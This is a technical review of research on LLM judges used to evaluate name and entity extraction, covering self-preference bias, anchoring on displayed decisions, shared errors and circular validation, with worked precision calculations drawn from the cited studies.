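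In the raw scores, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the others, and Qwen3.6-35B rated its own 0.90 points below. Nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly, so its preference for them was at least partly justified. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, compared with 0.18 when those two judges were included. Individual judges still varied considerably, so an average near zero does not show that any particular model is unbiased.

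In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Average scores were about 4.9 with the first label and 4.5 with the second, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. The effect may be smaller for matching names, which, unlike choosing story elements, is not a matter of taste. Even so, a name-matching prompt need not mention which model produced the name.

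### Four models judging one another's extractions

In *LeMat-Synth*, Lederbauer, Betala and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to name extraction. They used language models to read scientific papers and extract instructions for making materials, including the names of the target and starting materials. Four models served as both extractors and judges, scoring each extraction from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. For 59 combinations of a procedure and an extractor, scores were available from human experts and all four judges.

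| Model | Average score for its own extractions minus its average score for others' | Experts' ranking of its extractions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | +1.28 | Second |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +0.003 | Third |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.12 | First |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.67 | Fourth |

Gemini gave its own extractions an average score of 4.80 and the others 3.52. Adjusting for the experts' scores reduced this gap from 1.28 to 0.44 points, so about two thirds of Gemini's apparent self-preference reflected a difference in quality that the experts also saw.

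The same caution applies to the raw gaps for the other models. DeepSeek was harsher on its own extractions, but the experts ranked them last, so some of that harshness was probably justified. The experts ranked Claude's extractions first, so its small negative gap may mean it underrated its own extractions.

Even the 0.44 is uncertain, because the 59 combinations amount to about 15 per extractor and extractions from the same paper are not independent. In a separate ranking based on all scored materials, Gemini as judge placed its own extractions third of four, which is hard to reconcile with a lead of 1.28 points unless the two comparisons covered quite different sets of materials.

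One of Lederbauer and colleagues' examples looks like a shared error. A paper described a crystal grown "by floating-zone technique", and Gemini extracted the method as flux growth, which is a different process. As judge, Gemini gave the extraction 4.9 and did not mention the mistake. Claude and Qwen each gave it 3.5 and identified the method error as the main problem, while DeepSeek gave it 2.5. The human expert was also lenient and gave it 4.5, so even a person can miss a wrong term when giving an overall score. Asking whether each extracted term is correct would make such an error harder to miss.

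Comparing the judges with the experts itself required matching names, because they often wrote the same compound differently, such as "HA" or the chemical formula for hydroxyapatite. String comparison linked materials in only about half of the 34 papers, so Lederbauer and colleagues used a language model to propose further matches. An expert checked samples of its decisions and found that all 19 high-confidence matches and 15 of 19 medium-confidence matches were correct, but 4 of 13 pairs that the model had not proposed should also have matched. These samples are small, but they suggest that missed aliases were more common than incorrect matches, even for compounds with standard formulas.

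### Judging without a reference answer

Self-preference can be much larger when judges compare long answers and have no gold answer. In the medical study *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (September 2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues collected 13,760 judgements from eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. In the main experiment, all eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked the eight answers with their sources hidden. The main measure compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges give that answer. Because both ranks are for the same answer, writing a good answer does not by itself raise a model's measured self-preference.

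Every judge favoured its own answers, by an average of 1.22 places in a ranking of eight. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average slightly overstates how far judges moved their own answers, because moving an answer up also pushes the others down. Judges ranked their own answers about 3.4 on average, about 1.1 places better than the 4.5 expected without any preference.

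The result depended heavily on the measure. The judges also scored each answer from 0 to 5, and the difference between a judge's score for its own answer and the other judges' scores for it ranged from −0.75 to +0.67. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest figure, yet it ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competing ones. It evidently scored all answers strictly, and its competitors' answers most strictly. A judge can therefore score its own answers lower than other judges do and still distort a ranking in their favor.

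Hiding the models' names did not remove the effect. In a check on 200 questions, the average bias was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on conversation length.

Ansari and colleagues had not completed their review by doctors, so they could compare judges only with other judges. A judge might have ranked its own answer higher because it identified a strength that the others missed. This is unlikely to be true of all eight judges, but the study can't show how much of the preference went to wrong answers, which is the important question for someone checking names.

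*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 general, open-ended tasks and found bias both for and against models' own answers. Two further models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of ten, and the study treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The measure of bias is the share of pairs in which a model chose its own answer both times, minus the share in which it chose a preselected answer both times when both answers came from other models.

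LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other end, with 19.3% against 42.2%, or −0.229. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three were close to zero. One of those three, Llama 3.2 3B, almost never chose the same answer after the order changed, so its result reflects an inability to judge and is little evidence of its fairness. Yang and colleagues found no clear relation between the quality of a model's answers and its bias, so an evaluator can't assume a stronger model will be a fairer judge.

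These results also depend on how equal quality was determined. Yang and colleagues compared their equal-quality pairs with groupings by three human experts and found 79.8% agreement on deliberately difficult cases. Some of the measured bias could therefore be a justified preference for better output, or could reflect biases in the scores that two models assigned.

### Judging with a reference answer

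Studies that give the judge a reference answer report much less self-preference, but their tests would miss most shared errors. Ho, Boudin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, had four models both answer questions and judge answers. The judge's prompt included the question, the passage and the gold answer. They counted a case as self-preference when a model accepted its own answer and all six other judges rejected it. They then relaxed the rule to let one or two of the other judges accept it. The figures below are shares of the answers that exact matching had rejected.

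| Other judges that accept the answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2 7B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.77% | 0.63% | 0.26% | 0.14% |
| At most one | 12.04% | 2.06% | 0.77% | 0.34% |
| At most two | 14.77% | 4.48% | 1.62% | 0.85% |

Ho and colleagues reported no self-preference problem. The rates are tiny for the larger models, but the 5.77% for Llama 3.1 8B is too high to dismiss. It may not be self-preference, though, because a weak judge makes odd decisions about every model's answers. The table does not show how often Llama alone accepted answers from other models, so the two explanations can't be separated.

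The measure also becomes less sensitive as more judges share an error. If the extractor, its own model as judge and three other judges all mistake one person for another, the case does not appear in the table. The panel makes this more likely because six of its seven judges are Llama or Qwen models, the same families as the answerers. Low rates show that these models were rarely alone in accepting their own answers, but they do not put an upper limit on f.

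Some of the examples concern names. In one, Llama 3.1 8B was asked whom the composer Fauré had taught and answered Ralph Vaughan Williams, but the gold answer was Ravel. When it acted as judge, it accepted its own answer, while the other six judges rejected it. Vaughan Williams was a pupil of Ravel, so the model may have confused the two names both when answering and when judging. If so, the judge and the answerer share a mistaken association, and the same judge might well accept "Vaughan Williams" from another model.

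*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) uses a better comparison. The benchmark tests what models know about English and Kiswahili, and three judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google check the short answers against a list of accepted ones. Lelièvre and colleagues measured how often each judge accepted an answer that both other judges had rejected, and compared this rate for models from the judge's own provider with the rate for other models. This separates favouritism from general leniency. They report "no meaningful self-preference effect" in either language but give no figure.

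The judges' instructions left little room for favouritism. An answer could differ from a listed one only in capitals, hyphens or spacing, and the judges had to reject synonyms. All three judges agreed on 97.0% of the Kiswahili answers and 92.1% of the English ones. A name matcher under the same rule would also show little self-preference, but it would reject "Bob Smith" for Robert J. Smith, which defeats the purpose of using a language model. As in Ho and colleagues' study, an error that two of the judges accept would not be counted as an error.

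A reference answer and a narrow question probably reduce self-preference, since they leave the judge less room to reward familiar style or reasoning. But the studies differ in many other ways, including their models, tasks and measures, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference in self-preference is due to the reference. For name matching, a high f caused by shared errors is a more serious concern than self-preference, and neither Ho and colleagues nor Lelièvre and colleagues measured it.

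### What a ranking can show about family bias

Aperstein and colleagues built IRC-Bench with OpenAI models, but they argue that its ranking is evidence against family bias, because GPT-4o would have come first if their process had favoured OpenAI models. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote passages from oral histories to remove the names, and GPT-4o checked the quality of 500 of the results. Among systems that answered without a list of candidates, the best was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which gave the exact name in 38.9% of cases. GPT-4o reached at most 31.6%.

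The ranking can't test GPT-4o as a judge, because a program scored the answers by comparing each one with the gold name, ignoring only differences in capitalization and surrounding spaces. Any bias GPT-4o has as a judge could not have affected the scores.

Aperstein and colleagues had also given the winning Llama model an advantage over GPT-4o by fine-tuning only Llama on 17,971 passages from the same benchmark, all rewritten by GPT-4.1-mini. Without fine-tuning or worked examples, Llama scored 13.9% and GPT-4o scored 27.0%. The OpenAI models led among the systems without fine-tuning, but this isn't evidence of bias either, because they may simply encode more knowledge.

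Even if GPT-4o had scored the answers, a win for Llama would not have ruled out bias. If Llama's true lead were 12 points and the judge inflated GPT-4o's score by 5 points, Llama would still win by 7.

Aperstein and colleagues also point to the similarity of two percentages. GPT-4o judged that 42.0% of the sampled passages contained enough clues to identify the entity, and the fine-tuned Llama model named the entity correctly, allowing for aliases, in 41.4% of cases. But these could be largely different passages, so the similar totals are weak evidence that the judge was right about individual cases, and even weaker evidence that it would treat answers from OpenAI and Meta models equally.

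A suitable test would have GPT-4o match its own answers and Llama's to the gold names, and have people check the same answers. It would be evidence of dependence if GPT-4o accepted a larger share of its own wrong answers than of equally difficult wrong answers from Llama. Giving GPT-4o identical wrong names from both systems would then show whether the cause was self-preference or shared errors.

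## What happens when the judge sees the system's decision

An evaluator can ask the judge whether "Delta" in a news report means Delta Air Lines, or can show the judge that the extractor linked "Delta" to Delta Air Lines and ask whether the extractor was right. The two questions have the same answer, but the second reveals the extractor's decision, which could sway the judge regardless of the evidence.

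Ravideshik and Kejriwal, in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, tested the effect of showing the judge the system's decision on *entity alignment*, the task of deciding whether records in two knowledge graphs refer to the same thing. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between entities, such as a film and its director. They use the term *anchor bias* for a judge's tendency to justify the decision it sees instead of weighing the evidence, which would be a form of circularity.

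Their opening example is the 2001 film *The Fast and the Furious*, which a model wrongly matched to the franchise of the same name when it saw no decision. When the prompt showed the system's correct decision that the two records did not match, the model scored that decision only 3 out of 10. This error is not anchor bias as Ravideshik and Kejriwal define it, because the model rejected the decision it saw. The records' shared name and director seem to have misled the model both times.

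### Three collections, three judges and three prompts

Two of the collections, DBpedia–Wikidata and DBpedia–YAGO, pair records from general encyclopaedic databases. Ravideshik and Kejriwal built the third, which links 15,000 pairs of medical concepts from MeSH (the US National Library of Medicine's subject headings) and SNOMED CT (a clinical vocabulary).

The decisions came from two alignment systems and a reduced version of each. EasyEA uses a language model to choose among candidates, and NeuSymEA combines a neural network with symbolic reasoning. Only EasyEA and its reduced version ran on the medical data. For each system and collection, Ravideshik and Kejriwal took 250 pairs that the system had matched. They also drew 250 random pairs from the two databases, excluding any that the system had matched, and labelled them NON-MATCH.

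GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 scored every pair from 0 to 10 under three prompts:

| Prompt | System's decision | What the score means | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Shown | How well the evidence supports the decision | Eight reasoning steps, using only the records supplied |
| Short | Shown | How well the evidence supports the decision | None |
| Hidden-decision | Not shown | How likely the records are to denote the same entity | Six reasoning steps, using only the records supplied |

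Ravideshik and Kejriwal's main measure, which they call discrimination, is the chance that a random item from one group scores higher than a random item from another, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the scores do not separate the groups, and 1 means perfect separation. With the decision visible, discrimination ranged from 0.12 to 0.87. With it hidden, discrimination was 0.98 to 1.00 for NeuSymEA and 0.93 to 0.95 on the medical data. Ravideshik and Kejriwal treat values below 0.5 under the first two prompts as the sign of anchor bias.

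### What the discrimination figure compares

That reading holds only if the figures for the first two prompts compare correct decisions with incorrect ones, which is how the paper defines them. The detailed results in the appendices do not fit this definition.

When GPT-4o-mini judged EasyEA on DBpedia–Wikidata with the short prompt, the group counted as positive was almost certainly the 250 MATCH decisions, not all the correct decisions. At a threshold of 5 points, the judge's precision was 0.491 and its recall 0.964. Even if it accepted all 500 decisions, at most 0.491 × 500 ≈ 245 of them were positive, so the positive group has at most 245 / 0.964 ≈ 254 members. The number of correct decisions should be about 450. EasyEA's first choice is right for 80.6% of entities in this collection, so about 200 of the 250 MATCH decisions should be correct, along with practically all the NON-MATCH decisions.

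The figure therefore compares scores for MATCH decisions with scores for NON-MATCH decisions, and a value below 0.5 means only that the judge scored NON-MATCH decisions higher. A good judge should do this, because nearly all the NON-MATCH decisions are correct, while some of the MATCH decisions are wrong. The NON-MATCH decisions are easy because two records drawn at random are plainly different.

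A perfect judge would give 10 to every correct decision and 0 to every wrong one. Correct decisions of both kinds would tie, so the judge's discrimination would be half the share of MATCH decisions that are correct. The table estimates that share from each system's published accuracy.

| System and collection | Correct first choices | Perfect judge | Reported, decision shown | Reported, decision hidden |
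|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyEA, DBpedia–Wikidata | 80.6% | 0.40 | 0.23–0.53 | Not given |
| NeuSymEA, DBpedia–Wikidata | 80.3% | 0.40 | 0.15–0.45 | 0.98–1.00 |
| EasyEA, DBpedia–YAGO | 94.7% | 0.47 | 0.57–0.87 | 0.47–0.53 |
| NeuSymEA, DBpedia–YAGO | 97.3% | 0.49 | 0.12–0.51 | 1.00 |
| EasyEA, medical | 51.8% | 0.26 | 0.22–0.48 | 0.93–0.95 |

A perfect judge would score below 0.5 in every row, and could score much lower. If it gave correct matches 9 instead of 10 because incomplete records always leave a little doubt, its discrimination would be zero even though it made no mistakes.

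The lowest reported discrimination, 0.12, shows how misleading the measure can be. GPT-4o received this score on NeuSymEA's decisions for DBpedia–YAGO with the short prompt. Its precision and recall imply that it accepted about 499 of the 500 decisions, and that about 493 of these were correct. Nearly all its verdicts were therefore right, but this is not evidence of skill, because a judge that accepted every decision would have done as well.

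Ravideshik and Kejriwal acknowledge that random pairs are easy and argue that this makes their findings conservative, because harder pairs could only make discrimination worse. That would be reasonable if the figure compared correct with incorrect decisions. It does not, and easy pairs lower it by raising the scores for NON-MATCH decisions.

### Wrong matches that the judges accepted

The same results contain a worrying sign, though not the one the discrimination figure suggests. The system's wrong matches are the important cases for an evaluator of extracted names. Ravideshik and Kejriwal do not report how often the judge accepts these matches, but their figures allow a rough lower bound.

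On the medical data, about 130 of EasyEA's 250 matches should be correct and 120 wrong. With the short prompt and the decision shown, GPT-4o gave 6 points or more to 228 of the matches. Even if these included every correct match, they also included about 98 of the 120 wrong ones, a false acceptance rate of at least 80%. With the decision hidden, the count was 227. Similarly, on DBpedia–Wikidata, Claude accepted 242 of EasyEA's matches with the decision shown and 243 with it hidden, although only about 202 should have been correct.

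GPT-4o's judgments would give EasyEA a precision of 91% on the medical data, whereas its measured accuracy is 52%. Errors by the judge may not explain the whole gap. SNOMED CT divides concepts more finely than MeSH, so the gold list may count some acceptable matches as wrong, and the sample may have contained more correct matches than the system's overall accuracy implies. But if most of the disputed matches really were errors, hiding the system's decision from the judge did not expose them.

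For the same reason, the near-perfect results for the hidden-decision prompt show only that the models could distinguish the systems' matches from random pairs. They do not measure how well the models do the much harder task of distinguishing right matches from plausible wrong ones.

### The odd results on DBpedia–YAGO

EasyEA on DBpedia–YAGO is an exception to the pattern. Discrimination was high when the judge saw the system's decision and close to chance when the decision was hidden. Ravideshik and Kejriwal attribute the near-chance result to the collection's near-identical names, which they believe give the model little evidence to judge by.

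But random pairs should be easier to reject when true pairs have near-identical names. Jang, Kim and Ko (2026) found in *HELEA* that 99.92% of true pairs in the standard 15,000-pair version of this collection have identical names, while random pairs rarely do. A rule that checks only for identical names ranked the right entity first 99.9% of the time. For NeuSymEA, on the same collection and with NON-MATCH pairs supposedly drawn in the same way, the judge told matches from non-matches almost perfectly when the decision was hidden.

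A likelier explanation is that many of the pairs labelled NON-MATCH were true matches. With the decision hidden, GPT-4o gave 6 points or more to about 158 of the 250. The results for EasyEA's reduced version are more striking. Claude gave the MATCH and NON-MATCH pairs almost the same average score when the decision was hidden, but scored the MATCH decisions 9.34 points higher when it was shown. A good judge would do the same if nearly all 500 pairs were true matches, because it would approve of the MATCH decisions and reject the others. The sampling procedure that Ravideshik and Kejriwal describe should not produce such a sample, so only checking the underlying data could settle the question. Until then, the 0.87 at the top of their range is poor evidence about judges in general.

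### Flipping the displayed decision

To test whether the decision affected the scores, Ravideshik and Kejriwal switched MATCH to NON-MATCH, or the reverse, without changing the records. They did this for 100 pairs in each combination of system, collection and judge, then measured the average size of the change in score and the share of pairs whose score moved by more than 2 points.

| Judge | Average change, detailed prompt | Moved by more than 2 points, detailed prompt | Average change, short prompt | Moved by more than 2 points, short prompt |
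|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.3–4.3 | 53–64% | 5.5–7.5 | 76–90% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2–6.8 | 61–90% | 6.5–7.9 | 89–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.9–8.2 | 83–99% | 7.4–9.6 | 90–99% |

The test shows that reversing the displayed decision caused the judge's scores to shift, since nothing else in the prompt changed, but it does not show that the judge is biased. The judge was asked whether the displayed decision was right, and reversing a right decision makes it wrong, so a perfect judge would move from 10 to 0. A judge that approved every decision would give 10 both times. A large shift is therefore, if anything, evidence that the judge does not simply approve whatever it sees, and GPT-4o-mini's 53% is a worse result than Claude's 99%. Ravideshik and Kejriwal recognise that a good judge must respond to the reversal, and they describe the result as dependence on the label, not as proof of bias.

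They also measured the direction of the change, as the percentage of pairs whose score fell when MATCH became NON-MATCH or rose when NON-MATCH became MATCH. A good judge lowers its score whenever a correct decision becomes wrong. This measure counts that drop for correct matches but not for correct non-matches, so a good judge's result is about 50% or less. The results ranged from 17% to 80%, and most were near or below 50%.

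The clear exceptions were again EasyEA's decisions on DBpedia–YAGO, at 70% to 80% with the short prompt. Ravideshik and Kejriwal consider these the clearest sign that scores follow the displayed label. But if about 63% of the NON-MATCH pairs were really matches, as GPT-4o's scores suggested when the decision was hidden, a good judge would also reach about 80%.

The stronger judges changed their scores more when the decision was flipped, which Ravideshik and Kejriwal call the "frontier model paradox". This is a paradox only if changing the score is a fault, and they acknowledge that stronger judges may be better at noticing that a flipped decision is wrong. These judges' agreement with people, discussed below, supports that explanation.

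### Hiding the names

In a separate experiment, Ravideshik and Kejriwal tested which parts of a record the judges relied on by altering the records in 500 true matches from each collection in seven ways. They replaced the names with anonymous labels, removed 30% or 50% of the evidence, removed identifiers, changed surface details, rewrote the facts as prose, or shuffled their order. Shuffling served as a control because order should not affect whether two records match.

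On the medical data, hiding the names lowered the score by more than 2 points for 61% to 69% of pairs in six of the nine combinations of judge and prompt, and for 18% to 48% in the other three. No other change lowered the score that much for more than 7% of medical pairs. On the two general collections, hiding the names lowered it that much for at most 16% of pairs, and usually for fewer than 5%.

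Ravideshik and Kejriwal also compared how the judges ranked the medical pairs before and after the names were removed. For GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, under the short and hidden-decision prompts, the correlation between the two rankings was close to zero or slightly negative. Pairs that scored well with names were no more likely than others to score well without them.

They interpret this as reliance on memorised names, but names are also legitimate evidence. MeSH and SNOMED CT use different kinds of relations and share few attributes, so without the names a careful person might also conclude that the records no longer show a match. On the general collections, other facts, such as dates or places, can still link the records, which would explain why the scores there hardly changed. The large drops also occurred when the system's decision was hidden, so they are evidence about the judge's use of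 names, not about anchor bias.

Because the experiment used only true matches, it could not show whether names lead judges to accept wrong ones. Jang and colleagues partly tested this on 14,718 true matches from DBpedia–Wikidata and 15,000 pairs of different entities with shared names, such as the play and the ballet *Romeo and Juliet*. A neural model that saw only names accepted every pair. Their full system, in which the language model Gemma 4 31B also reads the facts linked to each entity, had a precision of 0.973 and a recall of 0.961. Language models can evidently help to reject namesakes when they have facts to compare, but this system includes a component trained on similar pairs, so an untrained judge might do worse.

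### Agreement with people

Ravideshik and Kejriwal themselves independently scored 102 pairs under all three prompts. About half were true matches, and the 52 non-matches included random pairs, pairs with similar names, and some of EasyEA's confident errors. The two agreed closely with each other, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.90.

The judges also agreed well with the average of the two human scores. With the detailed prompt, which shows the system's decision, kappa was 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Claude. Such agreement would be unlikely if the judges' judgement generally collapsed when they could see the decision. It is much more likely that the discrimination figure measures something else.

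When the decision was hidden, Claude's average distance from the human scores fell from 0.23 points to 0.12. The improvement is small, and it may come from the change of task, since Claude was then predicting a match instead of judging a decision.

Among the true matches alone, the correlation between judges and people was only 0.23 to 0.41 when the decision was visible. Ravideshik and Kejriwal note that people gave every true match a high score, and correlation is a poor measure of agreement when scores barely vary. The larger weakness is that both annotators knew the hypothesis and, under two of the prompts, also saw the system's decision. If the decision swayed people and models alike, their agreement would not reveal it. When the decision was hidden, the annotators still gave 6 points or more to about one non-match in six, so some of these pairs were hard for people as well.

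### Keeping the question the same

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner experiment, in which GPT-4.1 classified the same 441 marketing messages with and without an earlier label in the prompt, and nothing else changed. People had already classified each message as compliant, drifting from the declared campaign, or prohibited. An older classifier, built on Llama 3 8B, had labelled 219 of the messages correctly and 222 wrongly.

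Kapetanovic and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label for each of the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the wrong label on 17 (10.2%) of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without seeing a label.

The other 222 messages are closer to the problem of checking an extractor, because GPT-4.1 saw the classifier's real mistakes:

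| GPT-4.1's answer on the classifier's 222 errors | No label shown | Classifier's wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong label as the classifier | 65.8% | 81.5% |
| Correct label | 21.6% | 11.3% |

Showing GPT-4.1 the label halved the share of errors it corrected. This is good evidence of anchoring, since the question stayed the same and people had supplied the correct answers. The prompt with the label also said that the message was a revision and gave an attempt number, but mentioning only the revision had almost no effect.

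GPT-4.1 repeated about two thirds of the classifier's mistakes even without seeing its labels (first column). An evaluator who counted agreement with GPT-4.1 as correctness would have estimated the classifier's accuracy at 71%, when it was 50%. Showing GPT-4.1 the labels would raise that estimate to 79%, assuming its agreement with correct labels stayed the same. So in this case shared errors inflate the estimate by 21 points and visible labels by about 8 more. The proportions could be quite different for names.

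Warning GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier label helped here. It was then as accurate with a wrong label as without one, and only 7 of 163 correct answers (4.3%) switched to the wrong label. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not clearly help. In a separate test on one summary scored from 0 to 5, neither instruction reduced the effect of a low earlier score, so evaluators can't assume that a warning will work.

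The effect also differs between models. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models score 20 texts, with and without a random low score presented as an earlier result. With the low score present, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.3 70B's changed by 0.03 and Llama 3.1 8B's by 0.01. Scores from the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, changed by 0.25, so choosing a larger or smaller model does not reliably avoid the effect.

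Seeing a candidate answer need not compromise a judge if the judge works out its own answer first. Zhou (2026) tested this on school mathematics in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. A judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, but it accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing, even though it could see the candidate answer throughout. However, the judge could solve most of these problems. When checking extracted names, it may have no comparable way to work out which Smith a document refers to.

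The effect of wording is another reason to keep the question fixed. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, took 3,394 English questions about legal texts that offered two options, such as "valid" or "void", and rephrased them as yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o chose the second option 1,265 times in the original wording and 2,145 times when that option became "no". The other four models shifted the same way, though *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". Changing "Is this decision justified?" to "Are these the same entity?" could therefore alter acceptance rates even if the system's decision had no influence on the judge.

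For names, an evaluator could take pairs that people have already labelled, including similar names for different entities, such as Robert J. Smith and Robert K. Smith. The judge would always answer the same question: do these names refer to the same entity in this document? It would see each pair once with no decision, once with MATCH and once with NON-MATCH. If showing MATCH raises the judge's sensitivity by Δs and its false acceptance rate by Δf, it raises the judged precision of an extractor with true precision a by

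a·Δs + (1 − a)·Δf.

The two rates need separate measurement, because a single discrimination figure can hide the change. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) uses signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong, d′, from its reluctance to accept, c. With sensitivity s and false acceptance rate f, these are

d′ = z(s) − z(f) and c = −½[z(s) + z(f)],

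where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A lower c means the judge accepts more readily.

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct names and 10% of wrong ones when the system's decision is hidden, but 99% and 27% when MATCH is displayed. Its ability to tell correct names from wrong ones is unchanged, with d′ about 2.9 both times, but c falls from −0.18 to −0.86 because it accepts names more readily. If the extractor's true precision is 80%, its judged precision rises from 78% to 85%.

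## When the judge is also part of the extractor or of the reference data

If developers used the judge to build the extractor or the gold list, the score partly measures how closely they followed the judge. They may have used it to filter the extractor's output, to tune prompts and alias rules, or to write the reference answers. Hiding the extractor's decision from the judge is not enough to prevent this.

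### Filtering the output and then scoring it

*Taxonomy-Aligned Risk Extraction from 10-K Filings with Autonomous Improvement Using LLMs* (Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that extracts business risks from the annual reports (10-K filings) of large US companies. The pipeline has to assign every extract to one of 140 fixed categories, so the task resembles linking names to a register, even though the extracts are risks rather than names.

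Claude 4.5 Sonnet first lists the risks in a report, with a supporting quotation for each. An embedding model, which represents texts as vectors so that similar texts lie close together, then assigns each quotation to the nearest category. Some category is always nearest, even if none fits, so a separate model call rates each assignment from 1 to 5. The pipeline keeps only assignments rated 4 or 5.

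The judge rated 16,615 assignments, and 10,688 of them (64%) passed. From the published counts, the average rating was 3.75 before filtering and 4.78 after. Dolphin and colleagues do not offer this rise as evidence of accuracy, and it would not be any, because discarding low ratings raises the average even if the judge assigns ratings at random. They do say that the threshold ensures high precision, but they report no human check of the assignments. Two invented cases show how little the judge's own figures reveal:

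| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before filtering | 65% | 50% |
| Correct assignments that the judge keeps | 94% | 95% |
| Wrong assignments that the judge keeps | 9% | 33% |
| Share of all assignments kept | 64% | 64% |
| Correct after filtering | 95% | 74% |

The filter helps in both cases, but the judge's ratings can't tell an evaluator which case applies.

Dolphin and colleagues also ran a check that did not use the judge's ratings. They compared the risk categories of pairs of companies and found an average similarity of 0.254 within an industry and 0.156 across industries. The categories therefore carry real information about the companies. But a mistake the pipeline makes for every drug maker would also make drug makers look similar, so this check doesn't measure what share of the assignments is correct.

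### Why an earlier validation stops applying

Laura Dietz, who studies search engines, and several co-authors have described the general problem. Researchers compare a judge with people on the systems available at the time, find good agreement and declare the judge reliable. Developers then build the judge, or something like it, into their systems. Dietz argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that the earlier agreement no longer shows that the judge's rankings are right, because it now has to rank systems unlike those in the original comparison. Her extreme case is again BM25, whose perfect score is meaningless if its own top 20 results define relevance.

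Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, tested the argument on 75 entries to a search competition. The judge was UMBRELA, which uses a language model to grade a passage's relevance to a query. They re-sorted each entry's results by UMBRELA's grades, then scored the re-sorted results with both those grades and human ones. They measured agreement between rankings of the entries with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders.

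| Agreement between UMBRELA and people | Original entries | Entries re-sorted by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Tau, top 60 entries | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Pairs in opposite orders, top 60 | 8% | 18% |
| Tau, top 20 entries | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Tau, top 15 entries | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five re-sorted entries, tau was −0.40, meaning the judge and the human graders disagreed on the order of seven of the ten pairs. UMBRELA was already poor at ordering the best entries before the re-sorting, and people had graded only 27 queries, so some of the disagreement is probably noise. The inflation of scores is clearer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, twelve re-sorted entries scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human grades.

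A judge inside a system can still improve it, and Clarke and Dietz's results support this. Re-sorting by UMBRELA consistently improved the entries' scores under human grading. One competition entry re-sorted a standard baseline with a language model, which moved it from ninth place to fourth in the human ranking. But another entry, which the same team designed to exploit the judge, ranked fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under human grading. In extraction, *Noise or Nuance* (2025) reports that adding a language-model filter significantly improved the precision of extracted facts, although one strict filter lost many correct ones.

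Both claims can hold at once, as extractor A from the earlier example shows. It returned 1,000 names, of which 800 were correct, and the judge accepted 95% of the correct names and 60% of the wrong ones. Suppose its developers now use that judge as a filter:

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Correct names | 800 | 760 |
| Wrong names | 200 | 120 |
| True precision | 80.0% | 86.4% |
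| Judge's false acceptance rate | 60% | 100% |
| Judged precision | 88.0% | 100% |

The filter raises precision by 6.4 points but removes 40 correct names. The wrong names that remain are all ones this judge accepted, so if its verdicts are stable, it will accept them all again. The judge's overestimate of precision then grows from 8 points to 13.6. A false acceptance rate measured before filtering is useless afterwards, even though the judge has not changed. A different judge would also be affected, to the extent that it shares the first judge's errors.

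*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) went further with CRUCIBLE, a system that writes reports with citations. The judge, AutoARGUE, checks whether the citations support the text and whether the report covers a list of required facts. People had written these facts for 19 topics without a model's help. When CRUCIBLE discarded sentences that failed AutoARGUE's citation check, its citation score rose by 18% to 20%. When it also received the list of required facts, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on all four measures. The team then compared two reports on one topic, one from the basic system and one from a version with this inside knowledge, and could not agree on which contained more relevant facts.

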